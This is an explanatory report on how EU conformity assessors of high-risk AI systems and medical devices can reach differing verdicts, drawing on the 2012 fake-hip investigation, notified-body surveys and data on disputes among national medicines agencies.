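# When assessors of AI systems disagree: effects on safety, assessor shopping and trust, and how to reduce the differences

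## Who assesses AI systems in Europe, and how can their verdicts differ?

The European Union regulates AI mainly through the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It places its strictest pre-sale duties on *high-risk AI systems*. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples: software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people for credit, AI in robot-assisted surgery, and systems that identify people remotely by their bodily traits. Before a developer may sell such a system, either the developer or an outside organisation, depending on the system, must check that it complies with the law. Europe has many such organisations. They all apply the same law but make their own decisions, and approval by any one of them allows the developer to sell the system in every member state.

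Two of these organisations could therefore judge the same system differently, and approval from the more lenient one would be valid throughout the EU. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so most of the evidence on how often assessors disagree, and on the effects, comes from older fields with many assessors, especially medical devices.

### From application to certificate

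EU law treats software that looks for possible tumours on chest CT scans as a medical device, so it must satisfy the Medical Device Regulation, (EU) 2017/745, or *MDR*. The company that makes the software, the *applicant*, must put it through a *conformity assessment*, a check before sale that the product meets the legal requirements. The AI Act uses the same term. Its definition, in the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not specify who carries out the check, so a developer's examination of its own system also counts.

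The company begins by placing its software in a risk class. Under the MDR, software that informs a diagnosis belongs at least in class IIa. It moves up to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health, and to III, the top class, if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A missed tumour could arguably do either, so the class is open to dispute before anyone has looked at how well the software works. From class IIa upwards, the company may not approve its own product and needs a *notified body*, which is an organisation (often a private company) that an EU country has designated to carry out conformity assessments. The national authority that appoints and monitors these bodies is the *designating authority* ("notifying authority" in the AI Act).

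The company can pick any notified body in the EU whose designation covers this type of device, though it may not apply to two at once. It pays the body's fees and hands over a technical file, which sets out what the software is for, how the company built and tested it, the clinical evidence and the known risks. The body audits the company's procedures for design, testing and complaints (its quality management system), and reviewers examine the file. For devices in classes IIa and IIb, they may examine a sample from each group of similar devices instead of every file. Reviewers usually send questions, often more than once. The body can then approve the software, approve it for a narrower use (for instance, as a second reader beside a radiologist), ask for another clinical study, or refuse. An applicant that expects a refusal can withdraw. Two bodies can therefore differ a good deal without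 either of them refusing the software.

If the body is satisfied, it issues a certificate valid for at most five years. The company then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the *CE marking* and the body's four-digit number on the product. The marking shows that the product meets EU rules, so hospitals in every member state may buy it. The body then audits the company at least once a year.

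From August 2028, the same procedure will also cover the device's compliance with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, under the amended Article 43(3) (official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). These requirements concern risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The body must also assess the developer's quality management system under the Act. It may inspect the training and test data, run its own tests if the developer's do not convince it, and, as a last resort, examine the trained model. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the developer must retrain the system before applying again.

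### Which systems get an outside assessor

AI inside a product that other EU law already regulates, such as a lift, a toy or a medical device, goes through the assessment procedure in that law. The presence of AI does not by itself require an outside assessor. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows *harmonised standards*, the technical standards that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. The manufacturer can do this only if it also applies standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI.

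The Act's Annex III lists further high-risk uses, including hiring, education, credit and critical infrastructure. For most of these, the developer does the assessment itself. It checks its own quality system and documentation, signs the declaration and affixes the CE marking, and no outside assessor sees the system before sale.

Biometric systems are the exception within Annex III. These are systems for remote identification, for sorting people into categories by bodily traits, and for emotion recognition. A developer that has fully applied harmonised standards may choose between self-assessment and a notified body. If no standards exist, or the developer has applied them only in part, it must use a notified body. For systems that police, migration or asylum authorities will use, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. Late standards therefore push more biometric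 systems towards outside assessment when outside assessors have the least guidance.

Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. If one of these is high-risk and needs an outside assessment, the developer applies to the Commission, which entrusts the work to a notified body acting on its behalf. On that wording, the Commission picks the assessor. This is an exception to the applicant's usual freedom to choose, as is the rule for systems that police, migration or asylum authorities will use. Probably few systems will go through the Commission, mostly biometric ones, because the other uses in Annex III need no outside assessment.

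Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026 delayed the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on a condition being met, and Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes how the final deal set fixed dates instead. The legislators' reasons for amending the Act, given in the recitals, included delays in preparing standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until the developer significantly changes their design, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A chest-scan tool that a company first sells to private clinics in July 2028 could therefore run for years without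 any assessment under the AI Act.

Notified bodies need a designation under the Act as well. Those that already assess products must apply for it by 28 January 2028. Until then, they may assess AI inside those products if their designating authority has checked their independence and their competence in AI. A current count of bodies designated under the Act has to come from NANDO, the Commission's public database of notified bodies. A count from 2026 will be a poor guide to the eventual number, because existing product assessors still have more than a year to apply.

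Each body is also designated only for particular product laws and technologies. A new annex sets out the codes, with separate ones for systems that process structured data, sound, text or images, for generative AI, and for emerging kinds such as AI agents. The chest-scan company will need a body with the codes for medical devices and for image processing.

### Do medical devices stay under the Act?

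Annex I of the Act divides product laws into two lists. For products in Section A, the high-risk requirements apply directly alongside the product law. Medical devices are in Section A, so for now the requirements apply to them in full. For products in Section B, the only parts of the Act that apply are the rule that classifies them as high-risk, a provision on real-world testing, and a group of closing articles that mostly require the Commission to take the AI requirements into account when it writes rules for those products.

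Medical devices nearly moved to Section B in 2026. According to MedTech Europe, the device industry's association, Parliament supported moving the AI requirements wholly into product law, which would have given device makers a single compliance route, while the Council of national governments wanted to keep parallel requirements. The campaign group Health Action International objected in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that under Parliament's version medical AI would keep the high-risk label but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations. The May deal followed the Council on this point, and Parliament approved the package in June, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). In the final regulation only machinery moved to Section B, and the Commission must still write matching AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

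The AI Act's requirements for devices may become slightly less strict in any case. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit particular duties under the Act because a product law in Section A already protects people at least as well. These limits must not lower the overall level of protection.

A larger change could come from the separate reform of device law that the Commission proposed on 16 December 2025. Its official title includes an amendment to the list in Annex I of the AI Act (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Device makers had faced complying with two regimes at once, and Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* called the plan a "disruptive shift". Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The committee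 largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On the day of the vote, TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn their living from independent testing, so the alarm is unsurprising, but the warning would make little sense if the committee had removed the exemption. The committee's version therefore most likely still takes devices out of Section A.

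Parliament as a whole and the Council still have to agree on a text before the committee's position can become law, and the Council was defending parallel requirements only months ago. If medical devices do move, notified bodies would continue to assess chest-scan software under the MDR, and AI-specific requirements would apply only where device law contains them. The number of assessors would not change, and applicants could still choose among them.

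### Kinds of disagreement

A *split verdict* occurs when two assessors reach different conclusions about the same system, or about two systems alike in every relevant way. It helps to distinguish these two cases from each other and from a disagreement between an assessor and an inspector who examines the system later.

The clearest evidence of disagreement would come from two assessors judging the same system, but such cases are the hardest to find. An applicant normally pays for one assessment by one assessor, so nobody learns what an assessor in another country would have decided. A company that goes elsewhere after a refusal has usually revised its file in the meantime, so the new assessor judges something slightly different, and outsiders rarely see either file. A fair comparison needs either an experiment that gives several assessors the same file or a legal procedure that puts one application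 before several authorities, as happens with some medicines.

Disagreement over similar systems is easier to find. For example, one body might certify a lung-scan tool based on old patient records while another demands a new clinical trial for a competitor's tool. This may be a split verdict, or the tools may differ in their training data, the scanners they work with, or what their manufacturers promise. Being alike in every relevant way is a strong condition, and the comparison doesn't mean much until someone shows that the tools meet it.

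National *market surveillance authorities* check products already on sale. Suppose one finds that a certified tool misses too many tumours and orders the company to fix or withdraw it. The notified body that certified the tool may still have been right on the day it decided, because the authority has months of real use to go on, and perhaps complaints or a newer version of the software. For self-assessed systems, the authority can only contradict the developer, since no notified body ever gave a verdict.

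When a requirement has a right answer and assessors reach different verdicts, at least one of them has made a mistake. A mistaken assessor has either approved a system that does not meet the requirements (a *false approval*) or refused one that does (a *false refusal*). The disagreement alone does not show which mistake occurred, and assessors who agree can also be wrong, since they can overlook the same flaw.

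### Why assessors reach different verdicts

Much of the room for disagreement comes from the wording of the law. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, training data that are "sufficiently representative", and remaining risks judged "acceptable". If the chest-scan tool found 94 of every 100 tumours overall but only 86 of every 100 on images from older scanners, two assessors could both read the law competently and reach different verdicts. One might approve the tool with a warning in the instructions. The other might conclude that the training data do not represent the hospitals that will use it, and ask for retraining.

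Harmonised standards should leave less room for differing interpretations, because a developer that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers, and the assessor has something definite to check. Without standards, each body has to decide for itself how much evidence is enough. A recital of the 2026 regulation, in the text on the Future of Life Institute page, calls on the Commission and national authorities to prevent "inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement". Experience with medical devices suggests that the problem can last. Nine years after the MDR was adopted, the European Association for Nuclear Medicine was still asking for clear guidance to harmonise how it is interpreted (EANM, 2026). The request suggests that interpretations still differed, but it doesn't show by how much.

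Expertise varies too. A body may have decades of experience with implants and very little with image recognition. The effect of inexperience on a verdict is hard to predict, because reviewers who do not understand a test may accept it without question or demand more data to be safe.

Money could push verdicts in a more definite direction, towards leniency. The applicant chooses and pays the notified body, so a body known for being strict may lose business. But a designating authority can restrict or withdraw a body's designation, and a body with more work than it can handle has little need to please applicants. EANM wants more notified body capacity to reduce delays in device certification. If capacity is that tight, the commercial pressure to be lenient should be weaker than in a market where assessors have to look for clients, though it could grow as more bodies obtain designations.

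The remaining differences are due to chance in which reviewer gets the file, what that reviewer notices and which cases end up in the test. Say two assessors each test the tool on 200 scans with known tumours, drawn separately, and each requires it to find at least 90% of them. If the tool's true rate is 94%, both will almost always pass it, and they will disagree once or twice in a hundred such pairs of tests. If the true rate is exactly 90%, each test has a roughly even chance of passing it, and the assessors will disagree about half the time, even with the same rule, the same skill and no bias. This kind of disagreement is concentrated among borderline systems, so a reported rate of split verdicts depends heavily on how many such systems were assessed.

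Chance variation differs from *leniency*, an assessor's steady tendency to approve more than others do. Suppose two bodies judge the same 100 systems and disagree on 20 of them. If Body A approves 80 systems and Body B approves 60 of those 80 and no others, A is more lenient, because it approved all 20 of the disputed systems. If instead both bodies approve the same 60 systems and each also approves 10 that the other refuses, they still disagree on 20, but neither is more lenient than the other.

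The distinction matters for *assessor shopping*, which means choosing or changing assessor to get an easier verdict. An applicant who knows that A is lenient gains by going there first, but if the differences are pure chance, no first choice is better than any other. An applicant who can try again after a refusal gains in both cases, because 80 of the 100 systems would pass at at least one of the two bodies. Correcting A's leniency would not reduce chance differences, which call for clearer criteria, larger tests or a second reader.

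A body can also be lenient in only some areas. It may examine clinical evidence strictly but documentation loosely, or be strict with every technology except the one it knows least about. Its overall approval rate could then look ordinary even though applicants with a certain kind of product had good reason to seek it out.

Another reason approval rates are a weak test of leniency is that different bodies see different applicants. A body that approves 80% may be lenient, or it may attract companies with better products and better files. To find out which, somebody has to give several bodies the same files. Separating leniency from chance also requires enough files to show whether the disagreements mostly go in one direction, and ideally some files that the same body judges twice without knowing it.

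## How much do medical device assessors differ?

There appears to be no published study in which several notified bodies assessed the same complete file on a medical device. The available evidence comes from an undercover investigation in 2012, a Dutch re-examination of approved files, surveys of notified bodies about their own work, and complaints from doctors and manufacturers. These sources all suggest that practice differs between bodies, but they don't show how often bodies would reach different verdicts on the same device.

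### The fake hip

In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* newspaper posed as representatives of a Chinese company that wanted to sell an artificial hip in Europe. They had invented the hip, which they called the Changi TMH (Total Metal Hip), and modelled it on a real implant that had left the market in 2010 because of safety concerns. The ball and socket were both metal, and in such hips the surfaces can shed metal into the body as they rub together. According to the BMJ's press text, published by Medical Xpress as *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), the reporters' dossier disclosed that tests had shown potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body.

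The reporters presented the hip to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked for quotations. Europe had 78 such bodies for medical devices at the time. *Undercover action* (Godlee, 2012), by the journal's editor, reports that the team eventually submitted the full dossier to one of them. That body was happy with the design and said it would approve the hip, subject to manufacturing documents and a factory visit. None of the bodies issued a final certificate.

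Accounts differ slightly on how far the approvals went. Mesh Medical Device News Desk, a site that follows implant safety, reports that the full application was made in Slovakia. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* describes provisional approval in both Slovakia and the Czech Republic. Godlee was much closer to the investigation, so the Czech "approval" was probably a spoken assurance.

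Most of the reporters' evidence came from conversations. An official at ITC, a Czech notified body, said it was on the side of manufacturers and their products, "not on the side of patients". EVPU in Slovakia said it was prepared to "cross the line" and give advice, which the rules forbade. A Hungarian body said its clients rarely, if ever, failed. An employee of a Turkish body called certification a "money making business" in which notified bodies lowered their standards to attract work. Some bodies were willing to leave out crucial tests. Only a few said they would insist on a clinical study, and many could not say what form one should take. Certificate prices ranged from €2,750 to €50,000.

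Two of the bodies also had partners in Asia. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) reports that ITC's partner in Seoul said it could effectively guarantee the hip access to the European market. The Daily Telegraph's *faulty medical implants investigation* (2012) reports that the terms were $17,000 for certification, about four times what ITC's own office had suggested, and another $12,000 for consultancy from a sister company. An employee later admitted that the same people worked for both companies. The partner's general manager said that no client's application had ever failed. In Hong Kong, a partner of 3eC, a notified body in Bratislava, claimed a success rate of 100%.

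ITC responded that it had complied with the law, and its Korean partner called the Seoul meeting "simply a private talk" that had included some exaggeration. EVPU declined to comment. An SGS executive in Budapest had allegedly advised the reporters how to market the Chinese-made hip as European. SGS replied that its technical review would have found the problem and that the hip would not have received a CE marking, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*.

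Hungary's health authorisation office opened an inquiry, and the Ministry of Human Resources then announced that the country's notified bodies had known of the risks and acted lawfully. They had issued no certificate, signed no contract and made no offer, because they had too little data about the device. Team-NB, the notified bodies' European association, responded in *Telegraph article concerning potentially dangerous medical implants*. It said its members were committed to safety, accepted that the system needed better implementation, and announced that its voluntary code of conduct would become mandatory for all members.

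The Hungarian reply conflicts with the reporters' account less than it first seems to, since the reporters had accused Hungarian staff of giving improper advice and did not report a Hungarian approval. It also points to the investigation's main weakness as a test of how much assessors differ, which is that only one of the fourteen bodies that received an enquiry gave a verdict on the file, so there was no other verdict to compare it with. A body that raised no objection in a first meeting might have refused the hip after reading the file, as SGS said it would have, and one that did object might have accepted a better file later.

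The investigation provides much stronger evidence about false approvals. A notified body accepted a design even though the dossier it read disclosed potentially toxic metal levels. This undermines any general assurance that the technical review would have caught the problem, although SGS may have been right about its own reviewers.

The bodies did differ in what they told a prospective client in these conversations. Mesh Medical Device News Desk reports that only four of the 14 raised concerns about the implant. A manufacturer has to choose its assessor based on conversations like these, so the differences could steer applicants towards particular bodies even if the final verdicts would have been the same.

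Two people with knowledge of the system also said that notified bodies worked differently, though neither gave an example that anyone could check. A notified body employee told the reporters that the approach to certification "from one notified body to another differs". A reader commenting on the BMJ's main article, *How a fake hip showed up failings in European device regulation* (2012), wrote that three German TÜV companies followed "quite different internal policies" on clinical data.

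All this happened under the directives that the MDR replaced. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) lists imprecise requirements for designating and monitoring notified bodies among the faults of the old system. Countries have had to designate their notified bodies again under the MDR, and 50 had been designated by June 2025. The 2012 findings are therefore a poor guide to how much today's bodies differ.

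### A fruit net and nine mesh implants

The Dutch journalist Jet Schouten later ran a similar test for a television programme. She cut up the net from a bag of mandarins and presented it as a vaginal mesh, an implant for treating prolapse. In the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists podcast *How reporting on the medical device industry has changed*, she recalls hearing that selling it would be no problem. PMLive, a trade publication, reports that she convinced one notified body. Like the fake hip test, this one shows how little one assessor might ask for, but it doesn't compare assessors.

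The Dutch public health institute, RIVM, came closer to a second assessment when its staff examined the technical documentation of nine mesh implants for prolapse that Dutch hospitals were using. They concluded that the manufacturers had not properly substantiated the implants' safety and performance. Some manufacturers later told RIVM that their notified bodies had audited them again and found the improved files compliant.

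This disagreement is between assessors and a later reviewer, and the second round of audits covered files that the manufacturers had changed. The results don't show whether one notified body was more lenient than another.

### What notified bodies report about their own work

The Commission pays for a regular survey of notified bodies. The sixteenth round appears in the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) and covers the period up to 30 June 2025. All 50 bodies designated under the MDR took part.

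Each body reported how long it takes to issue a new certificate after signing a contract with the manufacturer. Some certificates cover only the manufacturer's quality management system. Higher-risk devices may also need a product certificate, for which the body assesses the device's documentation.

| Time from contract to certificate | Quality system only (45 bodies) | Quality system and product (37 bodies) |
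|---|---:|---:|
| Under 6 months | 2% | 0% |
| 6–12 months | 29% | 0% |
| 13–18 months | 62% | 62% |
| 19–24 months | 4% | 30% |
| Over 24 months | 2% | 8% |

For the quality system alone, the fastest body took less than six months and the slowest more than two years, so a manufacturer in a hurry has good reason to care which body it chooses. But slowness is weak evidence of strictness, because the total includes the time the manufacturer spends revising its documents. On average, the bodies estimated that they took 44% of the time and the manufacturer took 56%, though individual bodies' estimates of their own share ranged from 20% to 90%.

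The bodies rarely refuse applications. Since their designation, they had received 29,439 and refused 817, just under 3%. The same presentation also gives the total number of refusals as 1,115 and as 701, so the rate could be between 2% and 4%. The rate among decided cases must be higher, because many applications were still open.

The figure of 1,115 includes backdated data from one notified body, according to a note beside it. If those data account for the whole difference from 817, that body made at least 298 refusals, more than a quarter of the total. It might be unusually strict, but it might also be very large, attract many applications that it has no authority to assess, or count as refusals what other bodies record as withdrawals. Some bodies did list a customer's withdrawal among their reasons for refusal, so they clearly don't all count refusals the same way.

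The reasons for refusal are a poor guide to how strictly notified bodies judge clinical evidence. The most common was that the product fell outside the notified body's designation (24% of refusals), followed by an incomplete application (13%). About five in six of the recorded reasons concerned scope, paperwork, classification, the choice of procedure or a shortage of staff at the notified body. Findings such as "requirements not met" and "unresolved non-conformities" appear under "other", together with cases where the client had stopped replying. Many refusals have no recorded reason.

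The published results either pool the bodies' answers or show how many bodies gave each answer. They don't name the bodies, so nobody can use them to check whether the fastest bodies also refuse the fewest applications.

One notified body might also approve a device outright where another would restrict its use. In *Report on conditions on certificates by notified bodies*, Aranda López, Dobrzynska and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how often bodies attach such conditions. Their survey was part of CORE-MD, an EU-funded project on the evidence for high-risk devices. Thirteen notified bodies answered, but very few could say how many certificates they had issued, refused or restricted.

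The bodies that did report restrictions gave examples such as a surgical mesh, a leadless pacemaker and an implantable glucose sensor. Four certificates limited the device's intended purpose. Three other restrictions reflected the device's novelty and doubts about its safety and performance, and came with an instruction to run a follow-up study after sale. Aranda López and colleagues searched the research literature and found no article on such restrictions for high-risk devices. They concluded that notified bodies barely use them. Seven examples are too few to compare bodies, particularly when nobody knows which other devices were certified without restrictions.

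### Why approval rates by body would not settle the question

Assessors that apply the same standard can have very different approval rates because their applicants differ. In a hypothetical example, Bodies A and B each approve 95% of well-prepared files and 60% of poorly prepared ones. If 80% of A's files are well prepared but only 30% of B's are, A will approve 88% of its applications and B 70.5%.

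The mix of applicants can also hide a real difference. Suppose Body C is stricter than both with every kind of file, approving 90% of well-prepared files and 50% of poorly prepared ones. If 90% of its files are well prepared, it will approve 86% overall, and on a published list it would look far more lenient than B.

Notified bodies have different kinds of applicants. In the survey by the Austrian National Public Health Institute, 22 of the 50 bodies said more than 90% of their clients were small or medium-sized companies, while two said such companies made up less than half. Smaller companies may have less experience in preparing files, though the survey doesn't test this.

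The bodies also differed in their estimates of how many submissions arrived with satisfactory documentation. Fourteen put the share below a quarter, and one put it above three quarters. That body's clients may be exceptionally well organised, or it may accept files as complete that others would send back. Either explanation fits the answers, because each body was describing its own applicants by its own standard.

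Researchers could adjust approval rates for device type and company size, but not easily for what a manufacturer privately knows about the weak points of its file. If manufacturers with weak files seek out bodies they believe to be lenient, those bodies may have low approval rates because they receive more weak files.

### Why manufacturers find verdicts hard to predict

The BioMed Alliance, which represents 35 European medical specialist societies, argues that manufacturers cannot count on different notified bodies reaching similar results for similar devices. Its *Review of the EU medical device regulations* (2025) attributes this to gaps in the rules and to secrecy.

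The MDR requires manufacturers to have "sufficient" clinical evidence but does not define how much that is. The amount should depend on the device's risks, so the manufacturer must justify its choice and the notified body must decide whether it agrees. Even devices in the same risk class can need different amounts of evidence. A coronary stent and the introducer that gives doctors access to a blood vessel are both in class III, but the stent needs clinical proof that it works, while the introducer needs much less clinical study before sale.

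The Commission could leave assessors less room for judgement by adopting *common specifications*, which are detailed requirements for a type of product. It has adopted almost none for medical devices outside diagnostic tests. The main exception covers products without a medical purpose, such as non-corrective contact lenses. Guidance specific to coronary stents dates from the old directives, and the BioMed Alliance calls it seriously outdated. By early 2025, standards bodies had harmonised only about 20 international standards with the EU's device and diagnostic rules. Using these standards is voluntary, so a manufacturer may not know in advance which ones its notified body will consider relevant.

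Manufacturers can't learn much from earlier decisions either. Notified bodies owe their clients confidentiality, and because they are independent companies, the EU's freedom-of-information law doesn't cover them, unlike the European Medicines Agency. No public database shows what evidence they have accepted for similar devices. They also aren't allowed to advise a manufacturer on its development strategy before it applies. The secrecy probably helps differences last, since reviewers at one body have little chance to discover that another asks for more evidence.

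These are good reasons to expect assessment bodies to reach different verdicts, but the BioMed Alliance provides few measurements of such differences. Its direct evidence comes from manufacturers, who say unpredictable clinical requirements are one reason innovators may now have new devices assessed outside Europe first. Manufacturers have an interest in lighter requirements, and some may call a body unpredictable because it was strict with them. Results could also be hard to predict if every body were equally inconsistent from one reviewer to the next, even if none were more lenient than the others.

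The reasoning applies to AI better than the complaints themselves do, because the AI Act's requirements leave about as much room for judgement. The BioMed Alliance also warns that not every notified body will have the clinical expertise for very specialised devices, and gives a diagnostic system that uses a deep neural network as one example.

The European Commission has acknowledged inconsistency under both the old rules and the new ones. When it proposed replacing the directives in 2012, it wrote of "substantial divergences in the interpretation and application of the rules", as Building Better Healthcare's *Undercover probe reveals continuing failures in medical device regulations* (2012) reported. The Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025), which covers 2017 to 2024, found "inconsistent application of requirements" under the new regulations and listed it among the shortcomings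 that had made the system unpredictable and reduced the supply of devices.

The finding carries more weight than a complaint from industry because the Commission was judging regulations it had proposed, though it published the evaluation alongside a plan to simplify them. In the summary, the Commission gives no figure for the inconsistency and acknowledges limits in the available data. It also does not say how much of the problem lies with notified bodies and how much with the national authorities that supervise them.

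## How often do national medicines agencies disagree, and who settles it?

For some medicines, several national agencies consider the same application under EU law, and an agency that objects must explain why. Researchers can therefore count disagreements about the same file, which nobody has managed to do for notified bodies. *An analysis of marketing authorisation applications* (Ebbers, Langedijk and colleagues, 2015) found that agencies formally disputed 3.6% of such applications between 2006 and 2013. The agencies settled most of these disputes among themselves, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the European Commission settled the rest.

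### Two routes to approval in several countries

Some medicines, including new substances to treat cancer, HIV and diabetes, must go through EMA and receive a single authorisation for the whole EU. For most others, especially generics, a company that wants to sell in several countries applies to their national agencies through one of two procedures.

*Mutual recognition* is for a medicine that one country has already authorised. That country becomes the *reference member state*. Its agency sends its assessment report and the approved product information (the summary for doctors, the label and the package leaflet) to the agencies of the other countries where the company has applied. Those agencies have 90 days to recognise the authorisation.

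The *decentralised procedure*, which dates from 2004, is for a medicine that no EU country has authorised yet. The company applies in all its chosen countries at once, with one of them as the reference member state. That country's agency writes the assessment, and the other countries' agencies decide whether to accept it. If either procedure succeeds, each country grants its own authorisation, on the same terms as the others.

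Under Article 29 of the medicines directive, 2001/83/EC, an agency that would have judged a medicine differently can object only on grounds of "potential serious risk to public health". The official definition requires a significant probability that a serious hazard from the medicine, used as proposed, will affect public health. Ebbers and colleagues note that it remained unclear what qualifies. The objecting agency must give detailed reasons to the reference member state, the other countries and the applicant.

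Agencies can raise such an objection only against a positive assessment by the reference member state, according to EMA's *Questions & answers on Article 29(4) referral procedures* (2026). An agency that would have approved the medicine can't use this route to challenge a negative assessment, so the procedure guards against false approvals but does little about false refusals.

### From objection to binding decision

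An objection goes to a coordination group of the national agencies, which have 60 days to agree. The company can put its case orally or in writing. If the agencies cannot agree, the reference member state refers the dispute to EMA's committee for human medicines. The committee's chair appoints two lead assessors, one representing the reference member state and the other the objecting country. The committee then gives an opinion, and the Commission issues a binding decision. According to *Improving Risk Assessment in the European Food Safety Authority*, the Commission "mostly rubberstamps" EMA's opinions, so in practice the committee usually decides.

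A company can't end the dispute by withdrawing its application in the country that objected, because the other agencies will continue the discussion and it can still go to arbitration. To stop an arbitration, the company must withdraw its applications in every country of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and give up any authorisation it already holds for the medicine. Countries that accepted the original assessment may authorise the medicine during the arbitration if the company asks, but the final decision overrides theirs.

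In 2025, Germany and Sweden disagreed about Melatomed, a slow-release melatonin tablet for people aged 55 or over with insomnia. The company had developed it as a generic version of an existing medicine, Circadin, so it had to show that the body absorbs both at the same rate and to the same extent (EMA, 2025). It ran one study with the tablets taken on an empty stomach and one with them taken after a meal. The agencies looked separately at absorption in the first few hours and in the later ones. Every result was within the permitted range except the one for later absorption in the after-meal study.

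Germany, the reference member state, had assessed the tablet positively, but Sweden objected that the data did not show equivalence. Germany referred the case to EMA's committee on 7 October 2025. In its opinion of 11 December, the committee agreed with Germany because melatonin levels vary naturally over the day, and the studies had too few participants to account for this once the agencies split the results into two periods. The Commission's decision followed on 18 February 2026, according to EMA's *Melatomed and associated names*.

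These are the rules of the 2001 directive, as amended. A package of new EU medicines laws enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). All the figures below come from applications under the older rules, and later applications may have different deadlines and grounds for objection.

### The disputes of 2006 to 2013

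Ebbers and colleagues used public records of all 10,392 new applications that completed either procedure from January 2006 to December 2013. Of these, 78% were for generics. Agencies took 377 of the 10,392 applications to the coordination group.

The group agreed on 272 of these (72%), approving 239 medicines, while the other 33 applications were refused or withdrawn. The remaining 105 went to arbitration, where the committee backed 68 and 37 were refused. Overall, 70 of the 377 disputed applications (19%) were refused or withdrawn.

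The reference member state's approval therefore stood in about four out of five disputes, but agencies may have limited it to fewer patients or added stronger warnings. Ebbers and colleagues did not count such changes, which can matter a good deal. In the same researchers' survey of companies, 21% of respondents said their company had at least once decided not to sell a medicine in some country because of restrictions added during the procedure.

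Applications were most likely to fail when the dispute was over study design or whether a generic was equivalent to the original. A third of these failed, compared with 8% of those disputed over manufacturing quality or packaging. Another 30 disputes were about the wording of the product information, and only one of those applications failed. Some wording problems, such as a missing contraindication, can be dangerous, but the low failure rate suggests that agencies did not always reserve the term "serious risk" for medicines they wanted off the market.

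The share of applications that led to a dispute fell from 14.5% in 2006 to 1.6% in 2013. The agencies' judgements may have converged, helped by experience and by guidance on what counts as a serious risk. Companies may also have learned to submit better files, withdraw earlier, or avoid countries likely to object, which would reduce disputes even if the agencies' judgements had not converged. The records aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

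Mutual recognition led to disputes more often than the decentralised procedure (8.6% of applications against 1.8%). Ebbers and colleagues suggest this is because a reference member state is reluctant to change product information it has already approved. The rule on withdrawal probably matters too. A company in a decentralised procedure has no authorisation to lose, so it can withdraw everywhere and apply again with different claims or in different countries. Under mutual recognition, it would have to give up its authorisation for a medicine it may already be selling.

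Part of the gap may reflect timing, because mutual recognition was the more common procedure in 2006 and 2007, when disputes were frequent. But the switch to the decentralised procedure can't explain the whole decline. Even if every application in 2006 had used mutual recognition, the average rate of 8.6% would be well short of 14.5%.

Agencies disputed 10.5% of applications that came with a full set of the company's own data, but only 3.1% of those for generics. A generic leaves less to judgement because an agency can mostly check it against a known medicine using numerical limits.

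### Why did so many Danish approvals fail?

Once a dispute had begun, the outcome varied greatly with the reference member state. The UK was still in the EU at the time.

| Reference member state | Disputed applications | Refused or withdrawn | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Denmark | 54 | 29 | 54% |
| Germany | 68 | 9 | 13% |
| United Kingdom | 51 | 6 | 12% |
| Netherlands | 81 | 4 | 5% |
| Sweden | 37 | 0 | 0% |
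| All others | 86 | 22 | 26% |

Chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If each disputed application independently had a 19% risk of failure, the chance of a country having no failures in 37 applications would be about 1 in 2,000. But the failures may not be independent. For example, several generics can rely on the same study, and a flaw in it would make all their applications fail.

These figures are not enough to show that Denmark's agency was lenient and that the others caught its mistakes. The countries assessed different mixes of medicines, and the risk of failure varied with the type, from 30% of disputed respiratory medicines to 3% of those for cancer and the immune system. Ebbers and colleagues also had no count of the undisputed applications that each country handled, so we can't tell what share of all Denmark's applications its 29 failures represent.

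Companies choose the reference member state, and agencies compete for the work. Weak applications may therefore also have gone to Denmark for reasons that had little to do with how its staff judged them.

### Disagreements that never reached the coordination group

The public records leave out applications that companies withdrew before day 90 of mutual recognition or day 120 of the decentralised procedure. To estimate how many there were, Ebbers and colleagues surveyed 58 companies. Sixteen replied, describing 208 applications, about 11% of which had failed before any referral to the coordination group.

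That figure includes applications that the reference member state itself turned down, so it is not a rate of disagreement. But some companies probably withdrew because they expected an objection. In another 10% of the applications, the company withdrew in at least one country, and nearly all of these still gained authorisation elsewhere. Some of those withdrawals may also reflect disagreement, although companies said that most were unrelated to safety.

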